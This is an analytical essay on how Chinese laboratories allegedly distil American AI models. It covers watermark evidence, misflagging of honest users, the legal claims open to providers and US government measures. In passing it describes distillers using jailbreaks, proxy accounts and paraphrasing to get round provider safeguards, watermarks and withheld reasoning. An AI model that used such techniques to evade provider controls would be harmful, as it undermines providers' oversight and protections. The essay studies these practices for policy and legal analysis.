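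This happens because a student can do badly on a test and still have learned something that reinforcement learning can use. Suppose a student solves a hard problem in only 2% of its attempts. If it makes 16 attempts, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero did for each question, it has about a 28% chance of at least one success. Reinforcement learning can then make that success more common, but it can't help a student that never solves the problem. To stop a determined laboratory, a defence has to remove the student's occasional successes as well as lower its average score.

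These experiments used small models and mostly school mathematics, so the results might differ for a large model learning to write software. But every laboratory in the advisory can use reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's published method relies on it heavily. The strongest argument I can see for altering answers is that it raises distillers' costs, as Fable's safeguards apparently did for Zhipu.

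### Watermarks as evidence

A watermark leaves a statistical pattern in the teacher model's text, and a student model trained on that text may pick up the pattern. This doesn't stop the student from learning, but it could help with the largest gap in the public evidence, the link between an account that collected answers and a model that trained on them.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method the company announced in August. When several words would do equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey", a model normally picks one using a random number. The watermark instead bases the choice on a secret key and the preceding few words. The text reads the same, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices in a long passage match it more often than chance would explain.

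Researchers call a watermark "radioactive" if it leaves traces in a model trained on the watermarked text. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) found that these traces are clear in a fine-tuned model, whereas training on generated text without a watermark is hard to detect in realistic conditions. That difficulty is another reason to be cautious about OpenAI's claim that R1's reasoning resembled its own models'.

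The tests can be very sensitive. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports detecting the pattern with a p-value of 10⁻⁵ when no more than 5% of the fine-tuning data was watermarked. A model that had never trained on watermarked text would show a pattern this strong in only one of 100,000 tests. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) cites p-values below 10⁻³⁰ from earlier experiments.

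*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that a model can leave a mark on a student model through numerical scores alone. The student never saw the scoring model's writing, but it acquired a recognisable pattern in the form of its answers and its way of solving problems. The mark was still detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more than further training did. Distillers can also weaken ordinary text watermarks, for example by paraphrasing the answers before training on them.

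Claude's watermark won't settle the dispute over K3, however. Moonshot published K3's weights in July, before Anthropic said in mid-August that it would watermark future Claude models and, over the following months, older ones. Anthropic also introduced the watermark to comply with the EU AI Act's requirement that providers mark AI-generated content, rather than to catch distillers. The watermark is sparse in code, where many tokens have only one correct choice, and much of the traffic Anthropic attributed to Chinese laboratories was about coding.

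A positive result could also have an innocent explanation, because a laboratory could pick up the pattern from Claude's answers on the web. The watermark identifies Claude but not the customer, so it can't rule this out.

A provider could get around this by using a separate watermark key for accounts it strongly suspects. If that key's pattern later turned up in a Chinese model, the web would be a much less likely source of it. A wrongly suspected user would lose almost nothing, because the quality of the answers wouldn't change. But Anthropic has promised that its watermark reveals nothing about users or organisations, and a special key for suspects would come close to breaking that promise. An outside party would also need to check the result, since Anthropic holds the key and has a stake in the outcome.

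### How many honest users would get worse answers

A provider that alters the answers it gives to suspected distillers has to identify them first, and distillers are probably a tiny share of users. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to distillers, and its detector catches 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags only 0.5% of everyone else.

| | Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged |
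|---|---|---|---|
| Distillers | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Honest users | 999,000 | 4,995 | 994,005 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,945 | 994,055 |

The share of flagged accounts that really belong to distillers is

$$\frac{950}{950+4{,}995}\approx 16\%$$

The detector is good, but five out of six accounts it flags belong to honest users, because there are 999 honest users for every distiller. For 95% of the flagged accounts to belong to distillers, there could be only 50 false alarms, a rate of 0.005%, which is a hundredth of the detector's current rate.

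Running the detector repeatedly increases the number of honest users it wrongly flags. If it ran every week and its mistakes were independent, about 23% of honest users would get at least one false alarm in a year. In practice, it would repeatedly flag the same people, those who do a lot of programming or evaluation, so false alarms would affect fewer users but for longer.

According to CyberInsider, the agencies reserve altered answers for high-confidence cases, but the advisory's own summary recommends them for "suspected" attempts. The difference matters because a provider that altered answers for everyone the detector flagged would give worse service to 4,995 honest customers to reach 950 distillers. Combining the detector with other evidence, such as shared payment cards or false identity documents, would reduce mistakes, but only if the same honest customers don't trigger both. A company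 whose employees share a credit card and run many coding agents might trigger both.

Even a correct flag can harm customers who aren't distilling, because resellers mix distillers' requests with those of other customers. If Anthropic altered the answers for every account in a reseller's network, an office worker who had bought access from the reseller would get altered answers too, and couldn't tell whether Anthropic or the reseller was to blame.

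An honest user who is banned can complain, but one who silently gets worse answers keeps paying full price and may rely on flawed code or a mistaken reading of a contract. The provider also doesn't hear from the people it has wrongly flagged, so it can't easily find out how often its detector is wrong. SecureWorld adds that, now that the recommendation is public, legitimate heavy users may wonder whether they are getting worse answers.

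A provider could use a visible check first. Suppose it asked all 5,945 flagged accounts to verify who they were. If 98% of the honest users did so, about 100 honest accounts would remain unverified. If half of the distillers passed by buying false identities, the other 475 would remain unverified too, and distillers would hold about 83% of the unverified accounts. Silently altering answers would be much easier to defend for that group, especially if the provider limited how long it lasted and had a person review each case.

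However, the check would warn every distiller, which the agencies want to avoid. I think it is still worthwhile, because the alternative would affect many honest people and the distillers are likely to notice the worse answers anyway.

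## The terms of service as law

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their services to train competing models. Breaking those terms isn't a crime in itself, so a provider that wants damages or a court order has to sue. The result would depend heavily on what the contract says.

Developers who use Claude or Gemini through an API accept Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* or Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*. OpenAI has a services agreement for businesses (May 2025 version), and individual ChatGPT users accept its *Terms of Use* (2026).

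| | Competing models | Ownership of the answers | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | businesses may not "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete", with some exceptions | the customer "owns all Output" | individuals may not use it in "any U.S. embargoed country or territory" |
| Anthropic | no access "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic approves | the customer "owns its Outputs" | only regions that Anthropic supports |
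| Google | customers may not "use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services" | Google claims no ownership | only "within an available region" |

OpenAI's terms restrict what customers do with the answers, while Anthropic's and Google's restrict why customers use the service. Suppose a company asks Claude for help with ordinary programming and decides a year later to train a rival model on the saved conversations. This would plainly be a breach under OpenAI's wording, but under Anthropic's the company could argue that it never accessed Claude in order to train anything.

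The embargo clause has little effect on China because the United States has no general trade embargo against it. OpenAI keeps Chinese users out by leaving China off a separate list of supported countries.

The ban on training may also lapse when the contract ends. Neither OpenAI's business agreement nor Anthropic's lists it among the clauses that survive termination. Anthropic's adds a general phrase covering any provision that must survive "to fulfill its essential purpose", which probably includes the ban. If OpenAI terminated a distiller's contract, the distiller could at least argue that it was now free to train on the answers it had kept. Suspending the account instead avoids this problem because the contract stays in force.

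### A suit against a laboratory that used a reseller

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing buys ten million exchanges with Claude from a reseller in Singapore and trains a model on them, and Anthropic sues. The reseller accepted Anthropic's terms when it opened the accounts. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) says that American courts generally enforce terms that a user has clicked to accept. The reseller broke those terms, because Anthropic forbids unapproved resale and also forbids helping others train a competing model.

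But the laboratory never accepted the terms, and a contract binds only its parties, a principle lawyers call privity. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* notes that layers of accounts and intermediaries make it hard to establish who the parties are. Anthropic could try to prove that the laboratory controlled the reseller, as it alleges of MiniMax and its shell company. It could also argue that the laboratory deliberately induced the reseller to break its contract, which is a separate wrong that doesn't require the laboratory to have accepted the terms.

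A laboratory that bought transcripts from a data vendor, as SenseTime allegedly did, would be much harder to sue than one whose own employees opened accounts, because it may never have used Anthropic's service.

Finding the right forum is also difficult. Anthropic's business customers outside Europe agree to arbitrate disputes in San Francisco, before one arbitrator and under California law, after trying for 45 days to settle them. The reseller agreed to this but the laboratory didn't, so Anthropic would probably have to sue the laboratory in court. A California court would then have to decide whether it had jurisdiction over a company in Beijing. Anthropic would argue that the laboratory deliberately targeted a California company, and the laboratory would argue that it only did business with a firm in Singapore.

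Anthropic would then have to show what it had lost. At 2,000 tokens per answer and $15 per million tokens, the reseller would have paid it $300,000 for the output of these exchanges. Anthropic's main complaint is that the laboratory can now take its customers, but that loss would be very hard to recover because Anthropic's own commercial terms exclude lost profits and limit each side's total liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic could therefore normally recover at most about $300,000 plus whatever the reseller had paid for its prompts. If the reseller had used free trial credit, the limit would be zero.

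Companies usually limit liability to protect themselves from their customers, but Anthropic's limit also protects distillers. OpenAI drafted its business agreement more carefully, so it can claim lost profits from a customer who breaks the restrictions, and the limit on total liability doesn't apply to "willful misconduct". OpenAI's terms for individuals limit only its own liability.

But even OpenAI would have to prove that customers left because the rival model had learned from GPT, and not because the rival was cheap or had good engineers. The evidence about DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's K3 is far from enough to prove this.

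Finally, a U.S. company that wins its case may have trouble collecting in China. Both countries belong to the New York Convention, which requires courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards with few exceptions, but they have no such treaty for court judgments. A Chinese court may still enforce an American judgment on the basis of reciprocity, as a Wuhan court did in 2017 with a judgment from California. But Chinese law lets judges refuse if enforcement would harm the country's sovereignty, security or public interest. China's commerce ministry has called the distillation charges baseless, so a Chinese judge would have little reason to use that discretion in Anthropic's favor.

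Anthropic could therefore get a ruling against the reseller that is easier to enforce in China than the kind a case against the laboratory would probably produce. An order to delete the model would be even harder to enforce than an order to pay.

*License to Distill*, a legal analysis by Variant, an investment firm that regards distillation as a useful check on the big laboratories, calls Anthropic's position "a right without a remedy". That fairly describes a suit against a private company with all its assets in China. It is less true of Alibaba, which has a cloud business and listed shares in the United States. Resellers also need companies, bank accounts and servers outside China, so they may be more practical defendants.

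Guan, a legal scholar, calls the enforceability of these contracts "strong but limited by privity and jurisdiction". Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, are much more doubtful and think a court might refuse to enforce the training ban even against a customer who had plainly accepted it.

### Why the providers haven't sued

As of early December 2026, no American provider appears to have sued a Chinese laboratory over distillation. Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that no developer had sought damages or an injunction to enforce its terms. In August 2026, Variant was still discussing an Anthropic suit as a hypothetical.

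Distance is the obvious reason not to sue, but Henderson and Lemley give another that would apply even to a defendant in California. The providers train on text from other people's websites, many of which prohibit this in their terms. If a provider won, it would strengthen the case of any website that wanted to sue it for breaking those terms. If it lost, its competitors would learn that they could ignore the training ban, which still deters companies that want to avoid litigation. Henderson and Lemley suspect that Google has left companies that scrape YouTube alone for the same reason.

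A lawsuit would also force the provider to hand over internal records. Anthropic has kept secret how it traced accounts to particular laboratories, and it would have to reveal at least some of that to prove its case. The defendant would no doubt also ask about Anthropic's own training data.

### Copyright in the answers

A copyright claim would solve the privity problem, because copyright binds even people who never accepted a contract. But American law protects only works with a human author. Nobody at Anthropic writes Claude's answers, and the U.S. Copyright Office has repeatedly said that material generated by AI alone doesn't qualify. If a user contributes enough to an answer to count as its author, the copyright belongs to the user.

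The provider probably has no copyright in its model's output, though some scholars disagree. Variant cites Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, who argued in 2019 that the people who build a machine can sometimes claim authorship of what it produces. Even then, the provider has usually given its rights to the customer. OpenAI transfers any rights it has in the output. Anthropic does so only "subject to Customer's compliance with these Terms", so it could argue that a distiller, by breaking the terms, never received the rights.

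A provider could instead claim copyright in the model itself. Henderson and Lemley doubt that a model's weights qualify, since an automatic process sets them. In any case, a distiller never copies the weights. A claim to the collection of training texts has the same weaknesses. American law protects a collection only if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively, and taking most of the public internet involves little selection.

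The most helpful decision for a provider is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025). Ross, a start-up, used summaries of court decisions from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing research tool. The judge rejected its defence of fair use, the rule that permits some copying for new purposes. But people, not an AI model, had written those summaries, and the judge said the ruling didn't cover generative AI. The case was still on appeal in August 2026.

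Suing in China wouldn't obviously help. *China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Chinese decisions about generative AI, deals mainly with copyright. Chinese courts have been more willing than American ones to protect AI-generated works, but in the best-known case, from 2023, the Beijing Internet Court gave the copyright in an image to the person who wrote the prompts. By that reasoning, the distiller would own the copyright in a model's answers, because it wrote the prompts that produced them.

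American anti-circumvention law, which forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, has the same problem, since it requires a copyrighted work behind the lock. The parties would also dispute whether a lock had been circumvented. Variant contrasts two cases. In one, a company entered a rival's database with a password issued to someone else, and the court found no circumvention because the company had used the lock as intended. In the other, a company sold software that defeated Ticketmaster's test for telling people from machines, and the court thought this was probably circumvention. A reseller that opens Claude accounts under false names looks more like the first company, while one that fakes a face to pass an identity check looks more like the second.

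A provider could argue that its model contains copyrighted books and that its safeguards control access to them. Henderson and Lemley think no provider will want to argue this, because authors are suing AI companies on the theory that the companies' models contain their books.

### Trade secrets

Trade secret law is more promising, and it can also apply to a company that never signed a contract. It protects valuable information that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. It forbids getting that information by "improper means", which include misrepresentation, but allows reverse engineering, such as buying a product and taking it apart to see how it works.

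In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a company had used software to collect millions of life insurance quotes from a rival's website. Anybody could get a single quote, but a federal appeals court held that taking so many could be improper, because no person could have done it by hand and the quotes together revealed much of a secret database. Sending Claude 13 million prompts from fraudulent accounts seems very similar.

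Compulife's case differs because the company could point to its database as the secret. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, says that a distiller gets only the kind of answer any customer can get, which is hard to call a secret. Anthropic's own terms further weaken a claim to secrecy, because they treat a customer's prompts and answers as the customer's confidential information.

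Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* describes a broader theory, in which the secret is everything the model has learned, and the owner lets people use it only through controlled access. The Compulife case offers some support, since the company there also gave out its information one piece at a time. But according to Variant, no court has accepted the theory for an AI model. The theory would also be hard to limit, because if everything a model has learned is secret, a researcher who tests the model carefully enough might be taking a trade secret.

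Sokhansanj conceded in July 2026 that the case would be different if distillers could get a model's full hidden reasoning, but said there was no evidence that they could. In September, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had done so. If Anthropic can prove this, its claim is much stronger than one based on ordinary answers, because it deliberately withheld the reasoning and the laboratories had to defeat a safeguard to get it. Anthropic would still have to show that the reasoning was valuable as a secret, which may be easier for millions of traces than for one.

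The laboratory would answer that it had only reverse engineered a product. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* argues that someone who knowingly breaks an accepted ban on distillation loses that defence. It relies on cases such as *Bowers v. Baystate*, in which a court enforced a contract that banned reverse engineering. Henderson and Lemley note that courts are divided on whether to enforce such contracts, and that training on a model's answers may not count as reverse engineering. The argument also doesn't reach a laboratory that bought access through a reseller and never accepted the terms itself. A laboratory that used false names to get access would have a weaker defence, because the right to reverse engineer a product belongs to people who obtained it honestly.

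### Hacking and fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has, and it allows victims to sue. For years some courts treated any breach of a website's terms as a violation. The Supreme Court ended that in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who misused a licence-plate database by searching it for money had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to log in to it. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid Claude account doesn't violate the Act by training a model on Claude's answers.

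hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn had told it to stop. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court in California thought the company probably hadn't broken the hacking law, because anyone could see those pages without logging in. That reasoning is less helpful to distillers, since Claude's API isn't open to the public in that way. On LinkedIn's contract claim, the trial court later found that hiQ had breached the user agreement, partly through contractors who used fake accounts.

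A distiller who returns after a ban is in a weaker position. According to Variant, courts have accepted that someone who loses access to a login-protected service and returns through fake accounts is accessing it without authorisation. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a state website to get protected records. The case would fit relays that run on stolen API keys particularly well.

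A provider would have to prove that the person who came back was the person it had banned, or worked for the same company. Pooled accounts make that difficult. Anthropic could notify each laboratory it has identified that none of the laboratory's employees may use Claude. That would make it easier to argue that later access was unauthorised, whoever had opened the account.

The victim must also have lost at least $5,000. Some courts count the cost of investigating the intrusion, and Anthropic's would surely exceed that amount. Others require harm to the computer system itself, and a distiller who pays the normal price for its requests doesn't obviously cause any. The older claim of trespass to property usually fails for a similar reason, since the owner must show that the trespasser damaged the servers or interfered with their use.

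Ordinary fraud is a simpler claim. Someone gives a false name, address or payment card, and the provider relies on it to open the account and suffers a loss. It doesn't matter who owns the answers. But the reseller usually told the lies, so the provider would again need evidence that the laboratory knew about them and took part. Anthropic's limit on damages also covers claims other than breach of contract, but California law generally doesn't let people use a contract to escape liability for their own fraud.

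A provider could also sue for unjust enrichment, which seeks the benefit that the distiller unfairly gained instead of the provider's own loss. This would suit a case in which the answers cost $300,000 and saved the laboratory far more. But if the only unfairness is the copying, a court will probably say that copyright law governs the matter. A judge dismissed an unjust enrichment claim by authors against Meta for that reason.

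### When copyright law overrides a contract

Federal copyright law can preempt, or displace, a state-law claim that protects essentially the same rights as copyright, even if the material isn't copyrighted. The idea is that Congress left some things free for anyone to copy, and a company shouldn't be able to use a standard-form contract to prohibit that copying.

Courts disagree about when federal copyright law overrides a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a telephone database, although copyright didn't protect the listings. It reasoned that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everyone. Many courts have followed that decision. But in 2022 the federal appeals court in New York ruled against Genius, a website whose users transcribe song lyrics. Genius, which didn't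 own the lyrics, had accused Google of copying the transcriptions in breach of its terms. The court held that this contract claim was really a copyright claim. Henderson and Lemley consider Genius's situation almost the same as distillation.

The decision that worries providers most is *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data had copied public posts from X, formerly Twitter, and sold them. X sued for breach of its terms, although the posts belonged to its users. Judge William Alsup, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, ruled that X was trying to create "its own private copyright system". He gave three main reasons:

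| Judge Alsup's objection to X's terms | The same objection to a ban on training |
|---|---|
| X claimed an owner's power to exclude people from posts that belonged to its users | providers give customers the answers, then restrict what they may do with them |
| X would have prevented copying that fair use might allow | providers rely on fair use for their own training, then deny it to customers |
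| X would have taken material out of the public domain | most of the answers probably have no copyright |

Anthropic's position is close to X's but not identical. Bright Data took pages that X showed to the public for free, whereas Anthropic sells its answers to customers with accounts. Judge Alsup said his decision didn't concern contracts negotiated between two sophisticated companies. Anthropic's standard terms fall between that kind of contract and X's terms for public pages, since customers pay and click to accept but don't negotiate. His decision also doesn't bind other judges, and X settled in 2025 before an appeals court could review it.

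Making these distinctions would be embarrassing for Anthropic. When Reddit sued it for copying users' posts in breach of Reddit's terms, Anthropic argued that copyright law displaced Reddit's claims. In March 2026 a federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to a state court, where Anthropic raised the argument again. Nothing formally prevents Anthropic from taking the opposite position in another case, but the other side would quote its argument against Reddit.

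The Reddit ruling would help Anthropic against a distiller. The judge decided only which court should hear the case, but found that Reddit's claims went beyond copying because Reddit accused Anthropic of bypassing safeguards and misrepresenting what it was doing. Anthropic could make similar accusations against a distiller that used fraudulent accounts. A rule against false identities governs how people gain access, which copyright law barely addresses. The ban on training, which Anthropic cares about most, is more vulnerable to a challenge based on copyright law.

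Anthropic would still have to show that its loss came from how the laboratory gained access. Judge Alsup accepted that X's terms bound Bright Data but rejected X's contract claim, partly because X hadn't adequately shown that the access itself caused harm. If Anthropic's loss comes entirely from what the laboratory did with the answers, winning a claim that it used false names to gain access might bring Anthropic little in damages.

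### Bans on competing

A company can usually refuse to sell to a competitor, but selling to everyone on condition that they don't compete is more suspect. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), customers alleged that LinkedIn gave other companies access to its API only if they promised not to build rival products. The judge let the case continue, although he noted that the actual agreements might not contain such a promise.

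Anthropic's clause is open to the same complaint because it is broad. It covers any "competing product or service", which could include many products because Claude can write software, summarise contracts and answer customers' questions. A start-up that used Claude to build a coding assistant would be competing with Claude Code. Anthropic can approve exceptions and clearly wants start-ups as customers, but those start-ups depend on its goodwill. OpenAI's and Google's restrictions cover only competing models, and this narrower scope is easier to defend.

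To win under competition law, a distiller would usually have to show that the ban harms competition in the whole market, not only the distiller. That would be difficult when several companies sell leading models and anyone can download Chinese ones. The bans look more serious taken together, because a new company that wants to train on the outputs of the best closed models will find much the same restriction at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But similar clauses don't prove that the companies agreed on them.

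The providers have a reasonable defence of the ban on training with their models' outputs. Training a leading model costs a great deal, and if every customer could cheaply copy its abilities, a developer might sell only to a few companies it trusted. Variant expects American laboratories to move in that direction anyway, since a negotiated contract is harder to challenge and the customer is easier to sue. A ban that leaves the model available to everybody else may harm competition less than restricting sales to a few companies.

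Henderson and Lemley would prefer that legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. They worry that private bans discourage honest research as well as competition. They think courts should be more willing to enforce a clause against using a model for disinformation than one against training a rival, because the first serves the public interest and the second mainly serves the provider's.

### The charge of inconsistency

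Many people find it hard to sympathise with companies that trained on other people's work without asking and now object when someone trains on theirs. Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale" after its February disclosure. Sokhansanj, making the argument more carefully, notes that American laboratories learned from other people's writing, open-source software and published research, and argues that giving them broad rights to stop others from learning from their models would concentrate power in a few companies.

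Just Security replies that the two kinds of copying aren't equivalent, because the Chinese laboratories allegedly used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and because authors who think an American company has infringed their copyright can sue it in an American court. The second argument is strong, since authors have already won a large settlement from Anthropic, while Anthropic has little prospect of collecting from Moonshot. The first is weaker, because Reddit accuses Anthropic of evading its restrictions too.

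Just Security also argues that the government has a national security interest in stopping distillation, regardless of who behaved worse. That interest may justify government action, but it gives Anthropic no additional rights against a competitor.

Copyright law offers a better distinction. One of the main questions in fair use is whether the copy replaces the original in its market. A distilled model can do the same work as Claude for the same customers, whereas few people use Claude instead of reading a particular novel. In the case that book authors brought against Anthropic, the judge accepted that training on books was fair use but not that downloading them from pirate libraries was. A provider could consistently accept that result and say that learning from text is fine but getting it by deception isn't. But it would have to give up the claim that distillation is wrong in itself, and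 it would have no complaint against honest customers who trained on answers they had paid for.

American companies may also distil one another's models. On 30 April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether Musk's AI company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's models. WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models* reports that Musk first said AI companies generally do this. When Savitt asked whether that meant yes, Musk answered, "Partly." He added that it was standard practice to use other AIs to "validate" one's own.

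Musk's admission was made under oath, but it was vague. He didn't say which models xAI had used, how much output it had collected or whether any of it went into Grok. Validation could mean grading answers for training or just comparing two models' scores. His remark about the rest of the industry isn't evidence of what any particular company did, and he had a reason to make xAI's conduct sound normal.

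Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) suggests that the trial shows why technology companies don't usually sue each other, since lawsuits reveal so much. xAI would be a far easier defendant than DeepSeek if OpenAI wanted to test its training ban in court, because xAI is an American company with assets in the United States and its founder has already admitted some of the conduct. OpenAI doesn't appear to have sued xAI over distillation, so the difficulty of collecting money in China can't fully explain the lack of lawsuits.

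American firms also build on open Chinese models with the developers' permission, which can come with conditions. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires a company that sells access to the model to make a separate agreement once it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million a year. A licensor normally enforces such a condition by threatening to withdraw the right to use something it owns, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that anyone owns the copyright in a model's weights. If an American hosting company ignored the condition, Moonshot could have as much trouble enforcing its terms as Anthropic has enforcing its own.

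## Washington's measures and Beijing's answer

A government can penalise a laboratory in Beijing in ways that a private lawsuit can't, by cutting off its supply of American chips, freezing its dollars, and arresting its employees when they travel. U.S. officials already had most of these powers in 2026, and they accused Chinese companies of distillation throughout the year, in growing detail. But as of early December they don't appear to have penalised any company for it.

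### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, directed by Michael Kratsios, sent federal departments a memorandum known as NSTM-4. Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mostly in China, were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaking techniques to extract abilities from American models, according to Asia Times. He acknowledged that models made this way don't match the originals, but said they let foreign companies offer similar results on some benchmarks at lower cost. The memorandum also raises the concern that distillers can remove a model's security measures and mechanisms meant to keep it ideologically neutral, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*.

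The memorandum commits the government to telling American AI companies who is distilling their models and how, helping the companies coordinate against distillers, working with them on best practices, and exploring "a range of measures to hold foreign actors accountable". Sharing information could be the most useful of these, because the government knows things that the companies don't. For example, Anthropic might see that a company in Malaysia runs 500 suspicious accounts, and an intelligence agency might know who owns that company.

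NSTM-4 imposes nothing on Chinese companies. The Next Web describes it as a policy statement that lacks the force of an executive order or regulation, and officials announced no sanctions with it. Defense One notes that Kratsios named no companies in it. But the next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

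The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, welcomed the memorandum, but its *AI Distillation Attacks* points out that Kratsios didn't connect distillation to chip controls, consider that distillers could rent American chips in other countries, or say which legal powers the government would use. The Commerce Department has since restricted chip rentals abroad, which deals with part of the second problem.

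In June President Trump signed a broader directive, NSPM-11. It orders the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect American models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. Like NSTM-4, it instructs American agencies.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Eight days before the memorandum, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 on 22 April. According to IAPS, the committee also gave the Commerce Department the duties that the original text had assigned to the State Department.

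The bill's term for unauthorised distillation is a "model extraction attack". A company commits one if it extracts a closed American model's capabilities without permission, in order to train or improve another model, and does at least one of the following:

- gets around access controls, identity checks or regional restrictions
- uses false or unauthorised credentials
- breaks terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs for such training

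A foreign company that opened an account honestly could face sanctions solely for breaking an American provider's ban on training models on its outputs. The provider could therefore change what counts as an attack by rewriting its terms of service.

The bill protects only closed models, so it would not cover OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-20b, which the September advisory lists among the models Moonshot distilled. It also applies only to foreign companies, so it would not cover an American company that distilled a rival's model. A German start-up that trained on Claude's answers against Anthropic's terms would count as an "entity of concern", the bill's name for a possible target, even though Germany is not one of the bill's "countries of concern".

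Officials wouldn't need direct evidence that anyone had trained on the answers. They could infer a company's purpose from the volume and timing of its requests, a concentration on particular skills, coordinated accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic relied on much the same signs in February. Honest testers can also produce several of these signs, as Khilar's experiments showed, so the reliability of officials' conclusions would depend on how carefully they looked for innocent explanations.

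The bill also covers "fraudulent account network providers", foreign businesses that knowingly sell access to people whose location bars them from using a model. A reseller could qualify by serving ordinary programmers in Shanghai, even if nobody distills the model. The bill exempts services that only help people reach the internet for free expression, such as some VPNs.

However, the wording seems to miss some important resellers. It applies only to foreign entities, which probably excludes a shell company registered in Delaware. Officials also have to assess a provider only if it is itself an entity of concern. That definition may not cover an independent reseller in Singapore that has no Chinese owner and doesn't distil anything.

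If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, its main deadlines would be:

| Deadline | Date | What the government must do |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 29 June 2027 | finish assessing which entities of concern have distilled American models or supplied accounts |
| 210 days | 29 July 2027 | report to Congress, publish advice on defences, and vote on additions to the Entity List |
| each year for three years after the first report | 2028 to 2030 | update the report |

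The government would also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of companies and individuals that had conducted or directed attacks in the past year. It could keep the list online for up to five years. The President would be allowed, but not required, to block the property of the companies officials identified.

As introduced, the bill requires an Entity List vote only for attacks that happen after the first assessment. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges in 2026 wouldn't require a vote, although the government could still list the company under its existing powers. This limit gives a laboratory a good reason to stop before the assessment ends. It also makes the timetable odd, because officials would have only 30 days to identify a new attack and vote on it.

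IAPS cites a British government estimate that the leading Chinese open-weight models are about eight months behind the American frontier. In the seven months between the bill's passage and the first vote, a laboratory that was already distilling could make up most of that distance, at least to where the frontier stood when the bill passed. IAPS wants updates at least once a year for five years because models develop so quickly.

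Just Security expects the reports to fill the gaps left by the companies' own disclosures, including how much each laboratory depends on distillation. But the bill requires the reports to cover only the "economic and national security consequences" of successful attacks and doesn't explicitly require findings on each laboratory. The report could have a classified annex, and the public list couldn't reveal a provider's confidential information without the provider's permission. The public could therefore get an official list of names but little new evidence.

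### Progress in Congress

The bill had not become law by early December, and no Senate version appears to exist. In July, a commentator on the Chinese business site Huxiu wrote that the House had passed it, but may have mistaken the committee's unanimous vote for a vote of the full House. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, endorsed the bill on 30 June. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass it.

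Just Security thought in the spring that Congress might add the bill to the annual defence bill, which often carries unrelated measures. The House passed a defence bill in July, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released text negotiated with the House. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes several measures on chips but doesn't mention the distillation bill. The negotiated text runs to more than 4,000 pages, so this omission doesn't prove that none of the distillation bill's provisions got in, but a new sanctions programme for distillers would have been an obvious thing to report.

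A gentler House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, from Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Harrigan fears that Chinese companies can stay 6 to 12 months behind American companies for 5% to 10% of the cost, then overtake them if the American AI market falters, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack so as to exclude the ordinary sharing of open models.

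### What each power could reach

The government could already put a distiller on the Entity List or block its property, so the Huizenga bill would mainly add an investigation, a timetable and a public record.

| Power | Where it would hurt most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | laboratories that need American chips | a listed laboratory can keep distilling |
| Blocking sanctions | companies with American customers, suppliers or investors | American firms that host or build on Chinese models would suffer too |
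| Trade-secret sanctions | companies that extracted hidden reasoning | ordinary answers may not be trade secrets |
| Criminal charges | resellers and employees outside China | suspects inside China are out of reach |
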